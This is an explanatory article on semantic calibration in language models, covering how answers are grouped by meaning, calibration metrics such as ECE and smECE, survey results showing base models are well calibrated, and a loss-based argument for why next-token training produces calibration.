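# Semantic calibration of base language models and its loss after instruction and reinforcement tuning

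## How answers are grouped by meaning and their probabilities checked

A language model is semantically calibrated when how often it gives an answer matches how often such answers are correct. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so repeated attempts at the same question may yield different answers. If answers that turn up in 70 per cent of attempts are correct 70 per cent of the time, the model is semantically calibrated at that level.

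Researchers have found this match mostly in models trained only to predict text, and have often found it damaged in models later tuned for conversation or problem-solving. When the match holds, a user who knew the share could rely less on answers with a low one. The match also raises the philosophical question of whether the share is a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A share that matches how often answers are correct looks rather like a credence, though this is open to dispute.

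### From strings to answers

Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* to show why token probabilities alone do not measure confidence in an answer. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the question and the tokens before it. Suppose the three strings have probabilities 0.40, 0.15 and 0.25. The model will then name Paris at least 80 per cent of the time, although no single one of these strings has a probability above 0.40. Researchers don't need to combine strings for multiple-choice questions, because the letter of the option is a single token that holds the whole answer. They can compare that token's probability with how often the option is correct, which is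 a test of token calibration. For open-ended questions, they need a rule for deciding which strings' probabilities to add together.

That rule is the collapsing function, B. It takes a question x and a string z and returns the semantic class of z, meaning the group of all answers to x with the same meaning. The class probability of a class k is the total probability of its members:

P(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every string z for which B(x, z) = k

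Nobody can list all the strings, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and took the share that fell in each class. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and lower values concentrate it on the most likely tokens. If three one-token answers have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the first to 0.91.

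Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" fifty times and answers Canberra 35 times, Sydney 10 times and Melbourne 5 times. The estimated class probabilities are then 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Semantic confidence is the largest of these, 0.70. Semantic accuracy is 1 because the most frequent class is correct. It would be 0 if Sydney were the most frequent, regardless of how many replies named Canberra. If the true probability of Canberra is 0.70, its share of fifty sampled replies has a standard deviation of about 0.065, so the estimate is slightly rough.

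The collapsing function is often a second language model. For trivia questions answered in full sentences, Nakkiran and colleagues prompted Qwen3-14B-Instruct to extract a short answer from each reply, then to judge whether two short answers were equivalent, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" are grouped together. For math problems, where the final answer is a number or a formula, they only needed to extract the answers, standardize their formatting, and compare the strings.

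In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) instead used a natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, and grouped two answers when each implied the other. They warn that such models often fail to match "20" with "twenty" and sometimes merge neighbouring dates. To prevent these errors, they converted numbers and dates to a standard form.

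These errors change the measured confidence. If B wrongly split the 35 Canberra replies into groups of 20 and 15, semantic confidence would drop from 0.70 to 0.40 even though the model had not changed. Wrongly merging groups raises it. A judge's verdicts can also be inconsistent. It may match a first answer with a second and the second with a third, but not the first with the third. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, handle this by going through the replies in order and putting each into the first class whose first member the judge accepts as equivalent. The classes can then depend on the order of the replies.

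### Comparing confidence with accuracy

One question cannot show whether 0.70 was the right confidence in Canberra, because calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. The idea comes from meteorology, where tables comparing forecasts with outcomes go back at least to 1920. A calibrated weather forecaster is one for whom, for example, it rains on 10 per cent of the days with a forecast 10 per cent chance of rain. The semantic version uses questions instead of days. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, for every c, the most frequent class is correct for a fraction c of the questions with semantic confidence c.

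Few questions have exactly the same confidence, so the usual procedure sorts them into bins by confidence. In an invented test of 1,000 questions, every question has a semantic confidence of at least 0.2.

| Semantic confidence | Questions | Average confidence | Fraction right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 250 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
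| 0.8 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its number of questions: 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.40 × 0.05, or about 0.05. A reliability diagram plots each bin's confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This model's points all lie below it, so the model is overconfident; points above the diagonal would mean underconfidence.

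Binned ECE can miss miscalibration because opposite errors inside one bin cancel. If half the questions in the top bin had confidence 0.82 and accuracy 0.92, and the other half had confidence 0.98 and accuracy 0.88, the bin would show no gap. ECE computed without bins is discontinuous, as *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) describes. Suppose a model has confidence 0.5 on every question and is right on half of them, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence rises to 0.501 wherever it was right and falls to 0.499 wherever it was wrong, the exact ECE jumps to almost 0.5, because every answer at 0.501 is correct and every answer at 0.499 is false. It is less clear how much these faults matter in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) compared binned ECE with a smoothed alternative on image classifiers and found that the two stayed close.

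Błasiok and Nakkiran's smECE replaces bins with a sliding average. At each point on the confidence scale, it subtracts confidence from outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) for every question and averages the differences, with weights that fall off in a bell curve around the point. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages along the scale, giving more weight to stretches with more questions. If the bandwidth, or width of the bell curve, is 0.05, a question with confidence 0.70 has full weight at 0.70, about 61 per cent of that at 0.65 and 0.75, and about 14 per cent at 0.60 and 0.80.

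The original form of smECE has no setting to choose because, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the procedure picks the bandwidth that equals the resulting error. Nakkiran and colleagues instead fixed the bandwidth at 0.05, so that their values would behave like a binned ECE with bins of that width and be easier to compare with earlier work. Fixing the bandwidth weakens the guarantee. An smECE of 0.03 at this bandwidth ensures only that the model could be perfectly calibrated by moving its confidences by at most 0.08 on average.

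A wider smoothing kernel never raises smECE. The fixed width therefore gives a slightly lower smECE to models that would score under 0.05 with an automatically chosen width, and a slightly higher one to models that would score above 0.05. This makes the gap between well-calibrated and poorly calibrated models a little wider.

The number of replies sampled per question also affects measured calibration. With only one reply, the top share is always 1, so any model that ever errs looks overconfident. Lamb and colleagues varied the number of replies from 5 to 25 for one chat model on one set of questions. Measured calibration error fell as the number grew, and most of the drop occurred by about 10 replies.

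A model with a perfect calibration score can still be miscalibrated in two ways. Calibration is measured over a set of questions, so a model can be overconfident on history and underconfident on sport and still score perfectly on the two combined. The score also covers only the most frequent class of answers to each question. It does not test whether answers with a 20 per cent share, such as Sydney above, are right 20 per cent of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues regard calibration of the whole distribution as too strong a property to expect in general.

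### Other numbers called confidence

Researchers use the term semantic confidence for several quantities, including the share of the most frequent class. The best-known alternative is based on semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are across the classes: SE = −Σ P(k | x) ln P(k | x), summed over the classes. It is 0 when all replies fall in one class and grows as they spread out. Yu and colleagues convert it to a confidence with exp(−SE). For the Canberra split of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.80 and the confidence about 0.45.

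This score cannot exceed the top share, and it depends on how the remaining replies divide. If all fifteen wrong replies had named Sydney, the score would have been 0.54, while the top share would have stayed at 0.70. *BaseCal* (2026) rescales semantic entropy to run from 0 to 1 before computing ECE, which gives another value.

Lamb and colleagues compare seven measures. The simplest is the share of replies in each class, which Nakkiran and colleagues identify with their own definition. Others bring in the likelihood of each reply, adjusted for length by taking the geometric mean of its token probabilities. To see the effect, suppose that this adjusted likelihood is 0.6 for every Canberra reply, 0.5 for every Sydney reply and 0.4 for every Melbourne reply. The same fifty replies then give all of these values for the top answer:

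| Definition | Confidence in Canberra |
|---|---|
| Share of replies | 0.70 |
| Adjusted likelihoods summed within each class | 0.75 |
| Adjusted likelihoods averaged within each class | 0.40 |
| exp(−SE) | 0.45 |
| 1 − SE / ln 50, one way of rescaling entropy | 0.80 |

A model cannot be calibrated under all five measures at once on questions like this one. If answers with a 0.70 share are right 70 per cent of the time, exp(−SE) will make the same model look underconfident by 25 points. Studies also score correctness differently. Nakkiran and colleagues check whether the top class is right. Lamb and colleagues check up to four replies from the top class and accept the answer if any passes. Yu and colleagues report the average accuracy over sixteen replies, which for the Canberra split would be about 0.7, where Nakkiran and colleagues' method gives 1. An ECE of 0.10 in one of these studies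 and 0.05 in another therefore does not show that the second model is better calibrated. Comparisons within a study are much safer because every model is measured the same way.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still get most answers wrong, for example if its semantic confidence is 0.30 on every question and it answers 30 per cent of them correctly. An accurate model can also be poorly calibrated because it is underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when some base models reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, their most frequent answer was almost always correct but made up well under 100 per cent of their answers.

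Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the thousand questions in the table above, AUROC is about 0.76 if questions in the same bin are treated as tied.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a model can be well calibrated and have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. A model that is right 65 per cent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.65 has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, so its scores are useless for deciding which answers to trust. If half of a model's answers are wrong, and it scores every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, its AUROC is 1 but its calibration error is close to one half. Those scores can still be used to separate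 right answers from wrong ones, although they are not accurate probabilities.

Some studies report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. It combines a penalty for miscalibration with a term that falls as discrimination improves. In the invented test, the total is about 0.185, of which miscalibration contributes only 0.003. A change in the Brier score is therefore weak evidence about calibration unless the study reports the two parts separately.

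### How developers make the models

Every model in this field begins with base training, in which developers adjust a network to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The penalty for each prediction, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions, so researchers usually put a few worked questions and answers before the question they want to test; Nakkiran and colleagues used five.

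Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training, with the same loss, on example instructions paired with suitable replies. Preference optimization instead trains the model to produce replies that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Chat models, often labelled "instruct", have typically been through SFT and some form of preference optimization.

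Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits mathematics and other tasks with checkable results. A program compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. As Yu and colleagues point out, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whether the model produces it once in fifty attempts or every time.

Both base and tuned models can use chain of thought, writing out their reasoning before the final answer. The collapsing function then keeps only the final answer, so the probability of a class is the total probability of all responses that reach the same answer, whatever their reasoning.

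Lamb et al. and Yu et al. use "base" to mean an instruction-tuned model before they apply their own repairs. When Lamb et al. report that "base models" are poorly calibrated on trivia, they are describing chat models, so their result does not conflict with good calibration in models trained only to predict text.

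## What surveys of released base models found

The main evidence that base models are semantically calibrated comes from Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, who published more than 650 evaluations in November 2025. They tested models from four families whose weights anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Mistral AI's models. The 28 base models they tested range from half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other evaluations covered tuned models and answers with a chain of thought, and many of these showed poor calibration.

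### The questions and the prompts

The questions came from four public datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school maths word problems. OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level mathematics, though about 16 per cent of its problems derive from GSM8K. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions that its makers chose because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Nakkiran and colleagues took 10,000 random questions from each dataset, or all of them if there were fewer. None of the questions were multiple-choice, so the range of possible answers was very large.

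Each prompt opened with five questions and answers from the same dataset, which set the style of the reply. In the "concise" version, the answers were bare words, phrases or numbers. In the "sentence" version, they were complete sentences with deliberately varied structure, so that a model would phrase the same answer in several ways. The sentence version is the harder test of calibration over meanings because no single string is likely to have most of an answer's probability.

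In both styles the models had to answer mathematics problems without writing out any working. Even school problems are difficult this way, so the models gave many wrong answers and their confidence varied widely. If a model nearly always answered correctly, the results would show little about whether the answers it gives with 30 per cent confidence are right 30 per cent of the time.

### Small errors at every size

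Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, on all four datasets and in both styles. The clearest exception they identify is the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had a high calibration error when it answered GSM8K problems in sentences. Elsewhere they write that all the base models they tested were well calibrated without a chain of thought, but "nearly all" is more accurate.

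The results on OpenMathInstruct-2 give an idea of the size of the errors. These are smECE values for five of the base models:

| Base model | Concise answers | Sentence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.019 | 0.043 |

Even a perfectly calibrated model wouldn't score exactly 0 on this test. If its confidences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, chance alone would give it an smECE of about 0.007 on 10,000 questions. The models in the table score above this, so they are not perfectly calibrated, but their errors are only a few percentage points on problems they had to solve without writing anything down.

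Because the team scored each dataset separately, overconfidence on trivia could not cancel underconfidence on mathematics, though errors could still cancel within a dataset.

Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Developers often don't disclose how much computation and data they used to train a model, so Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale and compared it with calibration error. They found no correlation for base models answering directly, and most models were well calibrated even with under a billion parameters.

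Larger models know more, but a smaller model can still be calibrated if its answers vary across samples when it doesn't know. Small models could also be more overconfident than large ones, because they get fewer answers right. If a model gave the same answer in every sample to each question, its confidence would be 1. Its calibration error would be 0.75 if it got 250 of 1,000 trivia questions right, and 0.20 if it got 800 right.

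In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an earlier study of token calibration, Kadavath and colleagues reported that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues cite two later studies with similar results. These findings are compatible with the newer result because the tests differ. In a multiple-choice test, the model must know the answer and also match it to the right letter. A small model may do the matching badly, so its letter probabilities could be poor even if its free-form answers would have been calibrated. None of these studies tests that explanation directly. The newer result may also reflect a floor, because if the small models' errors are already around 0.02 or 0.03, scale can improve them only slightly.

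The team could test only base models that developers had released, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so the absence of a scale effect may not extend to the largest commercial systems. The four datasets also leave out questions on which common belief is wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a dataset built from popular misconceptions. If most writing on a subject repeats the same mistake, a model that imitates that writing will give the wrong answer in most of its samples, with high semantic confidence.

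In the abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Nakkiran and colleagues also call base models "remarkably well-calibrated" but describe the tasks a little more cautiously, as "various open-ended question-answering tasks".

### How far the measurements can be trusted

The most obvious worry about the survey is that a language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, did much of the grouping. It had instructions to shorten place names in full-sentence answers to their most precise part, such as "Seattle" for "Seattle, Washington". If it followed that rule literally, it would also have treated Portland, Oregon and Portland, Maine as the same answer. The grouping affects accuracy as well as confidence, because the team counted the top answer as correct if it fell into the same class as the reference answer. If the grouping model merged "1912" with "1913", it could raise the tested model's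 confidence and also mark its wrong answer as right. The two errors would partly offset each other, so the calibration error would change little. Nakkiran and colleagues do not report comparing the grouping model with human graders.

The concise mathematics answers never went through the judge, so its mistakes can't have affected the calibration errors in the concise column of the table above, which are all between 0.017 and 0.030. For mathematics answers in sentences, the judge only extracted the number or formula, and a program compared the results. The judge's mistakes could still matter for trivia, where people and places have several names, but they can't explain the whole result.

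The concise mathematics answers have a different weakness. Some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt called for a bare answer, so the team discarded any reply to the concise prompt with more than about 15 characters before the first line break. This was reasonable for a study of direct answers, but it means that confidence was measured only among the short replies. If 20 of 50 replies were too long and 18 of the other 30 agreed, the model's semantic confidence would be 0.60, although only 36 per cent of all its replies were short and gave that answer.

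The filter can also remove correct answers. Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting code. Half the square root of three becomes "\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}", which has 18 characters, so the rule as described would discard it. On a question with this answer, only wrong replies in that notation would pass the filter, and the model would look overconfident. The size of this effect depends on how many replies the filter removed, which the team does not report. The sentence answers had no such filter and were also well calibrated, which suggests that the filter did not create the result. Each answer style has a flaw that the other lacks, so their agreement is better evidence than either alone.

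#### The largest share is too large on average

Counting samples introduces a bias that better grouping cannot remove. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, prove that the largest share in a set of samples is, on average, higher than the true probability of the most likely answer. Each answer's share is correct on average, but picking the highest share favours answers that were overrepresented in that set by chance, an effect called the winner's curse.

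The bias is negligible when one answer is much more likely than the others. If the true probabilities are 0.70 for Canberra and 0.20 for Sydney, Canberra will almost certainly get the most replies out of 50, and its share will average 0.70. But if two answers each have a probability of 0.50, one will usually get more than 25 of the 50 replies by luck, and the larger share will average about 0.556.

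For two leading answers with equal probability, the bias from Wang and colleagues' formula is approximately

0.40 × √(p / n)

where p is the combined probability of the two answers and n is the number of replies. With p = 1 and n = 50 this gives 0.056. Halving the bias takes four times as many replies.

The bias can be larger when answers are scattered more widely. If a model gives each of twenty answers to a hard question a probability of 0.05, each answer will appear an average of 2.5 times in fifty replies, but the most frequent answer will appear about 5.8 times on average, a share of about 0.116. If the model is calibrated, the most frequent answer to questions like this will be right 5 per cent of the time, so sampling alone will make the model look overconfident by between six and seven percentage points.

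This bias makes models look more overconfident than they are, so it can't have made overconfident base models look calibrated, but it could have hidden underconfidence. On questions with answers as scattered as those in the twenty-answer example, a model that gave its leading answers a true probability of 5 per cent but was right 12 per cent of the time would have looked perfectly calibrated. Since the errors in the table are 0.043 or less, either such questions were not in the majority or a little underconfidence offset the bias.

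The bias also makes Nakkiran and colleagues' finding of no scale effect more convincing. Weaker models should scatter their answers more, which would inflate their shares and make them look worse calibrated than strong models.

Wang and colleagues propose choosing the top answer from one set of samples and measuring its share in a separate set. The luck that made the answer win the first set has no effect on the second, so its average share there is its true probability, which would be 0.05 in the twenty-answer example. As an estimate of the probability of the model's real favourite, this share is biased downward, because a runner-up sometimes wins the first set. Using one set for both steps biases the estimate upward. Wang and colleagues show that the downward bias is smaller than the upward one when the leading answers are nearly tied and larger when the lead is somewhat wider. When one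 answer is far ahead, the two methods barely differ. The existing data could be reanalysed this way by using 25 of the 50 replies to each question to choose the answer and the other 25 to measure its share, although the choice would be noisier.

Checking only the most frequent answer leaves out the most on such hard questions. If a model's top answer makes up 15 per cent of its replies, the test does not check the other 85 per cent.

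### Different wordings of one question

All the base-model results come from questions in their original wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. One example is "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", which might be rephrased as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" A model's distribution of answers may differ greatly between the two wordings. The study used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset.

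Their idea is that a model's answer distribution for a meaning should be the average of its distributions over all the ways to express that meaning. If there are m equally likely wordings t₁ to tₘ, then

Q(meaning) = (1/m) × [Q(t₁) + Q(t₂) + … + Q(tₘ)]

where Q(t) is the distribution of answers to wording t. In their main comparison they drew six replies per question, either all from the original wording or one from each of six paraphrases. They then measured how spread out the replies were and tested whether the spread predicted which answers were wrong.

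They also divided the total spread into the average spread among replies to the same wording and the spread between the average replies to different wordings. If a model responded only to the meaning of a question, the second part would be close to zero.

Cox and colleagues found that sampling across paraphrases gave a better measure of uncertainty without reducing accuracy. They call this better calibration, but they report AUROC, which measures discrimination, so their result does not contradict the finding that base models are calibrated. A model might give the correct answer about Balfour's successor in 90 per cent of its replies to one wording of the question and 50 per cent of its replies to another. It would still be calibrated on both sets of wordings if, over many questions, the answers it gave 90 per cent of the time were right 90 per cent of the time, and those it gave 50 per cent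 of the time were right half the time.

Averaging over wordings could make a calibrated model less calibrated. Suppose two wordings of a yes-or-no question each give "yes" a calibrated share of 0.8, and the two are independent pieces of evidence. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "yes" is right would be about 0.94, but the average share would still be 0.8. A single model's replies to two paraphrases are far from independent, so the real effect would be smaller. Still, better discrimination from paraphrasing does not show that the averaged shares match accuracy.

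The study narrows what semantic calibration means, because a class probability belongs to a model together with a particular prompt, and a different wording may produce a different probability. Nakkiran and colleagues show that base models are calibrated across a whole dataset in both of the answer styles surveyed, but a model could still have different confidence in each style on the same question.

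### Chances stated in the prompt

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (October 2024), Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues reached a conclusion that looks more like a direct conflict. They gave models sentences that fix the probability of each continuation. For example, if someone reaches blindly into a bag with 17 red and 99 blue marbles, the probability of drawing red is 17/116, or about 0.15, and they argue that a model completing the sentence should give "red" that probability. They tested eight open models in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and four of OpenAI's GPT models.

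The researchers used three sets of problems: 165,000 about coloured marbles, 33,600 word problems about other kinds of objects and people, and 4,500 that asked for a random whole number from a stated range. For each problem, they added up the probabilities of the valid options, counting variants with a capital letter or a leading space. They then measured how far the probabilities were from the correct ones.

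Lovering and colleagues found large errors in tuned models. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7 per cent, when the correct probability was 50.2 per cent. GPT-4o-mini often chose whichever option came first in the sentence, regardless of the numbers.

The base models had a different problem, which was that they put little probability on any of the valid options:

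| Problems | Probability that base models gave to all valid options together |
|---|---|
| Coloured marbles | 0.30 to 0.54 |
| Word problems | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Random numbers from a range | 0.82 to 0.96 |

Lovering and colleagues do not think the ratio between "red" and "blue" means much when their combined probability is only about 0.30. A low total does not necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the problem. A sentence about a marble's colour can continue in many grammatical ways without naming the colour as the very next word, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for this. They explicitly asked only the tuned models to match the numbers in the text. For two of the three sets, then, the evidence on base models is mostly about which word comes next and is hard to interpret as evidence about their estimates of chance.

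The bigger difference is how the two studies define calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compare a model's confidence with its accuracy over many questions that have settled answers. Lovering and colleagues compare its probabilities with the chances stated in a single text about coloured marbles, where no colour is the correct answer. A model could do well on the trivia questions and badly on the marble problems, because the trivia result is an average over questions and doesn't depend on following arithmetic in the prompt.

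A dataset of real random draws would test both kinds of calibration at once. Suppose someone drew one marble from each of a thousand bags, each containing 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and a model predicted "red" with a confidence of 0.997 every time. It would be right about half the time, so it would be badly miscalibrated in the survey's sense too. Nakkiran and colleagues included no questions of this kind, so their results don't show whether base models would be calibrated on them.

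## Why next-token training should produce calibrated answers

Developers do not train base models to be semantically calibrated. Log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and no step of base training groups answers by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration still follows from log loss. If a model's confidence were systematically wrong, a simple adjustment to its answers would lower its loss, and no such adjustment should remain for a well-trained model. They prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest.

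### What overconfidence costs

Their example is a model whose semantic confidence is 70 per cent on a group of questions but whose top answer is right on only 60 per cent. The model would do better if it multiplied the probability of every string expressing its top answer by the same factor below 1, then rescaled all its probabilities to sum to 1.

The right factor is the correct odds divided by the model's odds. The model's odds for its top class are 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33, and the correct odds are 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. The factor is therefore 1.5 / 2.33 = 0.643, which is exp(−0.44). After the adjustment, the top class has a probability of 0.60, and the total probability of the other classes has risen from 0.30 to 0.40.

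This makes matters worse on the 600 questions where the top class is right. The probability of the correct answer shrinks to six-sevenths of what it was, and the log loss rises by 0.154. On the other 400 questions the correct answer lies outside the top class, so its probability grows by a third and the loss falls by 0.288. The average change is

0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023

so the model saves about 0.023 nats per question (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). It doesn't need to know which 400 questions it gets wrong, because it applies the same factor to all 1,000.

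The wording of the answers makes no difference to the saving. The probability of a string is the probability of its class times the probability of that wording given the class, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

−ln p(string) = −ln P(class) − ln p(wording | class)

The adjustment changes only the first term. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.50 and "It's Canberra" 0.20, these fall to 0.43 and 0.17, still in a ratio of five to two. The reduction in loss is the same whether the text after the question is a single word or a full sentence, so a loss computed on tokens can depend on a model's confidence in a meaning.

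The possible reduction in loss shrinks quickly as the gap between confidence and accuracy closes. A model with a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65 could lower its loss by only 0.006 nats per question, and one with the same confidence and an accuracy of 0.68 by less than 0.001. Removing the last few points of miscalibration therefore barely lowers the loss, so errors of two or three points, like those in the survey of base models, are about what one might expect to remain even if the argument is correct.

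### Calibration as a flat point of the loss

The example generalises to a theorem. Let c be the model's semantic confidence on a question, and let τ be any rule that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. The rule defines an adjusted model:

- for strings in the top class, new probability ∝ p(z | x) × exp(τ(c))
- for all other strings, new probability ∝ p(z | x)

In the example, τ(0.70) is −0.44. A model is locally loss-optimal against these adjustments if none of them lowers its average log loss for any choice of τ. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in its top class if and only if it is locally loss-optimal. The theorem holds for every model, every distribution of questions and answers, and every collapsing function B.

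The proof rests on the slope of the loss. Imagine turning the adjustment up gradually from zero for all questions with the same confidence. At the start, the slope of the average log loss equals

confidence − accuracy

which is 0.10 in the example, so the loss falls if the model moves the other way and lowers its confidence. If the model is calibrated, the slope is zero at every confidence level. The log loss is convex in these adjustments (its graph curves upward, with no separate dips), so a zero slope means that no adjustment helps. Conversely, if no adjustment helps, the slope must be zero at every level, because otherwise a small step up or down would lower the loss.

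Nakkiran and colleagues also prove a version of this result for models that are only nearly calibrated. If e is the calibration error, measured without bins or smoothing, the best such adjustment lowers the loss by at least 2e² and at most 4e nats per question. For a model with an error of 0.10, the reduction is therefore at least 0.02 nats, close to the 0.023 in the example. If the best adjustment lowers a model's loss by no more than 0.002 nats, its calibration error must be about 0.03 or less.

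Local loss-optimality is a much weaker condition than low loss. A small model that gets few capitals right can have a high log loss even if changing the probabilities of its top answers would not lower it. The theorem assumes nothing about accuracy or model size, which is consistent with the survey's finding that larger base models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. It applies to the model's own distribution, which means sampling at temperature 1. On one-token answers, a lower temperature would raise a calibrated model's confidence without making its top answer correct more often.

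The theorem applies to any grouping B, including answers grouped by length or by first letter. It doesn't show that models are calibrated over any particular grouping. To use it to predict calibration over meanings, one also has to show that training would find the adjustments for semantic classes.

### Adjusting one token at a time

A classifier, such as a network that labels photographs, outputs its confidence directly, and one extra layer could change every 0.70 to 0.60. A language model does not output its semantic confidence in an answer. That confidence is the total probability of the vast number of strings that express the answer, and the model can change it only by changing its next-token probabilities at each step of generation.

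Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the change at each token is nevertheless simple. Let g be the probability that the answer will end up in the top class, given the tokens so far and the candidate next token. The adjusted probability of the candidate is

new probability ∝ original probability × [1 + (exp(τ(c)) − 1) × g]

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia with probability 0.70, but should do so with probability 0.60. Its answer can begin with "Canberra", with "Sydney", or with "The", which leads to "The capital of Australia is" and then a city.

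| First token | Original probability | Chance of ending in Canberra (g) | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| The | 0.45 | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.457 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |

"The" loses less than "Canberra" because an answer that begins with it may still name another city. When the model reaches the city in the longer sentence, the same formula reduces Canberra's probability from 0.667 to 0.5625. Canberra's total probability is now 0.343 + 0.457 × 0.5625 = 0.60, as required.

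The formula has only two inputs besides the original token probability, the confidences c and g. Nakkiran and colleagues state a theorem that a small circuit with a fixed number of layers can turn the original model into the adjusted one if it is given c and g. They informally say that a model "knows" its confidences if a small circuit added to the network could compute them. A model can know its confidences in this sense without knowing the right answer. If it would answer Canberra about 70% of the time, the circuit only has to be able to compute that probability before the model produces its first word.

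That seems plausible for a short factual answer, but much less so for a long calculation, which the model writes out because it could not have given the result straight away. The theory therefore predicts that chain of thought can break calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues tested this prediction too.

### Proof and assumption

The full argument has three links, and only the last has a complete proof.

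| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model knows its confidences, the adjustments are easy for it to learn | A proof that a small circuit can represent them |
| If the adjustments are easy to learn, pretraining leaves no gain from them | An assumption, with proofs for idealised training |
| If the adjustments offer no gain, the model is calibrated | A proof |

The first link has a gap, because a small circuit may exist that training never finds. The second and most important link is an informal claim by Nakkiran and colleagues that if fine-tuning could easily teach a model to behave like its adjusted version, then pretraining has already captured any gain the adjustment offered. By "easily" they mean with LoRA, a lightweight method that trains a small add-on while the original network stays fixed.

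They take this assumption from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), which studied yes-or-no predictions. Log loss and squared error are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probability. Training on such a loss does not guarantee calibrated forecasts, although many practitioners believed it did, because a real model can produce only some of the possible forecasts, and the best of those might be miscalibrated.

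Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to a single measurement x. Half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the ranges overlap, between −1 and 1, a case is equally likely to be positive or negative. Outside the overlap, x determines which it is. The curve that minimises log loss gives a probability of about 0.8 just below x = 1, where the true probability is 0.5. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher log loss than the curve because it doesn't separate the cases outside the overlap.

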